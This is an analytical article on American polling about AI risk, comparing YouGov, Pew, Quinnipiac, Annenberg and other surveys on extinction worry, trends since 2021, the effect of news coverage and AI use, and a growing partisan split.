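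The answer options also affect poll results. In YouGov's poll, 18% were not sure, while only about 2% gave no answer in Quinnipiac's. Excluding those people raises YouGov's figure from 45% to 54% and Quinnipiac's from 73% to about 74%. The remaining 20-point gap could come from the wording of the questions or from changes in opinion during the six months between the polls, which included the Hugging Face attack and Coxon's resignation.

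Some of the concern isn't specific to AI. In another survey, YouGov asked about "a technology" ending the human race, without naming one, and 41% were at least somewhat concerned, close to the 45% for AI. In an earlier YouGov poll, about 70% were at least somewhat concerned about nuclear weapons ending the human race, and 51% thought humanity was at least somewhat likely to die out within a thousand years.

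News reports of polls sometimes drop distinctions that the pollsters made. According to Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026), Politico's survey of 2,064 adults found that 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Politico summed this up as 63% saying that AI "could destroy humanity one day", which is fair. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* described all of them as afraid, though a person who sees a moderate risk may not be. Landymore (2026) went further in Futurism with *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, but without the 26% who saw a moderate risk, the figure falls to 37%.

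The headline on Landymore's article says the public is terrified, and the summary line says most Americans are "buying" AI leaders' claims about their powerful technology. Together they combine alarm with dismissal, because "buying" implies that people have fallen for something. It also implies that they got the idea from the executives, whom most Americans don't trust.

### Concern over time

One poll can't show whether worry about AI is growing. Our World in Data notes that comparable long-run data on attitudes to AI is rare, because most surveys measure them at a single point in time. A few pollsters have repeated their questions.

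Pew Research Center (2026) has asked Americans since 2021 whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. (The 2021 wording was slightly different.) The share who were more concerned was:

- 37% in November 2021
- 38% in December 2022
- 52% in August 2023
- 51% in August 2024
- 50% in June 2025
- 52% in June 2026

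Almost all of the increase came in the first eight months of 2023. Since then the figure has hardly moved, although the warnings have continued. Pew's question is about daily life, so it may miss changes in how people feel about extinction.

YouGov has repeatedly asked people how concerned they are that AI will end the human race. In November 2023, 43% were very or somewhat concerned, assuming the published figures list the answers in the usual order (YouGov, 2023). The share was 37% in March 2025 and 43% that June (YouGov, 2025), and 45% in the spring of 2026. Concern barely rose over the whole period, though the two 2025 polls alone would suggest a rapid increase.

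The biggest change is that liberals now worry more than conservatives. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023, compared with 61% and 44% by September 2026.

### Did the coverage cause the worry?

Heavy coverage and rising concern often come together. Pew's 14-point jump in concern in 2023 fell in a period that included both open letters and Hinton's resignation. In September 2026, YouGov introduced a poll titled *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* by mentioning that week's warnings. The warnings may not have caused the worry, since other things happened at the same times.

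ChatGPT came out two weeks before Pew's December 2022 survey. By the following August, when Pew asked again, millions of people had tried it or heard that a colleague, student or employer was using it. The two surveys can't separate the effect of using a chatbot from the effect of reading that chatbots might lead to extinction. Pew also didn't ask about extinction, and someone could become more concerned about AI in daily life because a chatbot wrote their child's homework.

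Using AI may change people's opinions of it, but polls disagree about the direction. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked in June and July 2026 about AI's impact on the United States over the next ten years. Its report, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), found that 54% of people who hadn't used AI in the past month expected a negative impact, compared with 29% of heavy users. In the earlier YouGov poll on the causes of extinction, 63% of frequent users were worried about AI, compared with 37% of people who never used it. The questions differ, so both findings may be right. Someone who uses AI all day may find it helpful but be alarmed by its abilities. Neither poll shows that using AI changes anyone's mind, because people who like AI will choose to use it more.

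Americans also worry about AI's effect on jobs. Pew found that the share expecting AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% in August 2024 to 71% in June 2026. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, write that concern among young adults has kept rising, and they connect it with fear of losing work. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (September 2026) found that people who expected AI to take jobs were also more pessimistic about it in other ways.

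Incidents are harder to separate from coverage because most people learn of them from the news. If people read in the newspaper that a bridge collapsed and start avoiding bridges, the collapse is the reason. Most Americans had never dealt with Hugging Face, and few would have known of the attack on it without press reports. Those reports may well have raised concern, but that would not show that reporters exaggerated or that a calmer headline would have left readers less worried.

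Editors also respond to their audiences, as NPR's did when listeners wanted more stories about AI after Coxon resigned.

There is little sign that the burst of warnings after Coxon's resignation quickly soured the public's general view of AI. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported a March Quinnipiac poll in which 55% of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up 11 points from April 2025. At the end of September 2026, after the warnings, the figure was 53%. The increase came before the warnings and while more people were trying AI. TechSpot (2026) reports that the share who had never used AI tools fell from 33% to 27% over the same year.

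The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken over the four days to 20 September. It found that 39% of respondents thought AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August, and 69% said they had followed the news of companies calling for a slowdown. The September poll had 1,277 respondents, and if August's was about the same size, the three-point rise could easily be chance.

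These questions are about AI in general, and a person could become more afraid of extinction without changing their view of AI's everyday effects. Quinnipiac's question about survival would be a better test, but only if the pollsters ask it again.

Interviewing the same people twice is a better method, because the second sample can't just happen to contain more worriers. The Annenberg survey interviewed 1,241 Americans in February and March 2026 and again in June and July. Anthropic announced Mythos between the two rounds. The share expecting AI to have a negative impact on the country went from 42% to 40%, well within the margin of error. The share who opposed new data centres in their area rose from 49% to 61%, so people's attitudes could change a good deal in four months.

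Even this comparison has a weakness as a test of the Mythos coverage, because much of the public may have missed the announcement. The share of people who had heard at least a moderate amount about AI was 78% in the first round and 76% in the second. To measure a warning's effect, a pollster would also need to ask people whether they had seen it and account for differences between people who follow AI news and those who don't.

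The partisan split is the hardest pattern to explain by coverage alone. Liberals and conservatives lived through the same three years of warnings, but only liberals became more worried about extinction. The two groups may have read different outlets, or followed politicians they trusted, since Donald Trump favours fast development. Polls differ on how wide the split is. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans considered AI's risks very serious. A CBS News poll of Americans from the same week found that views didn't closely follow partisanship. In Politico's poll, 17% of people on the left and 17% on the right thought that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity.
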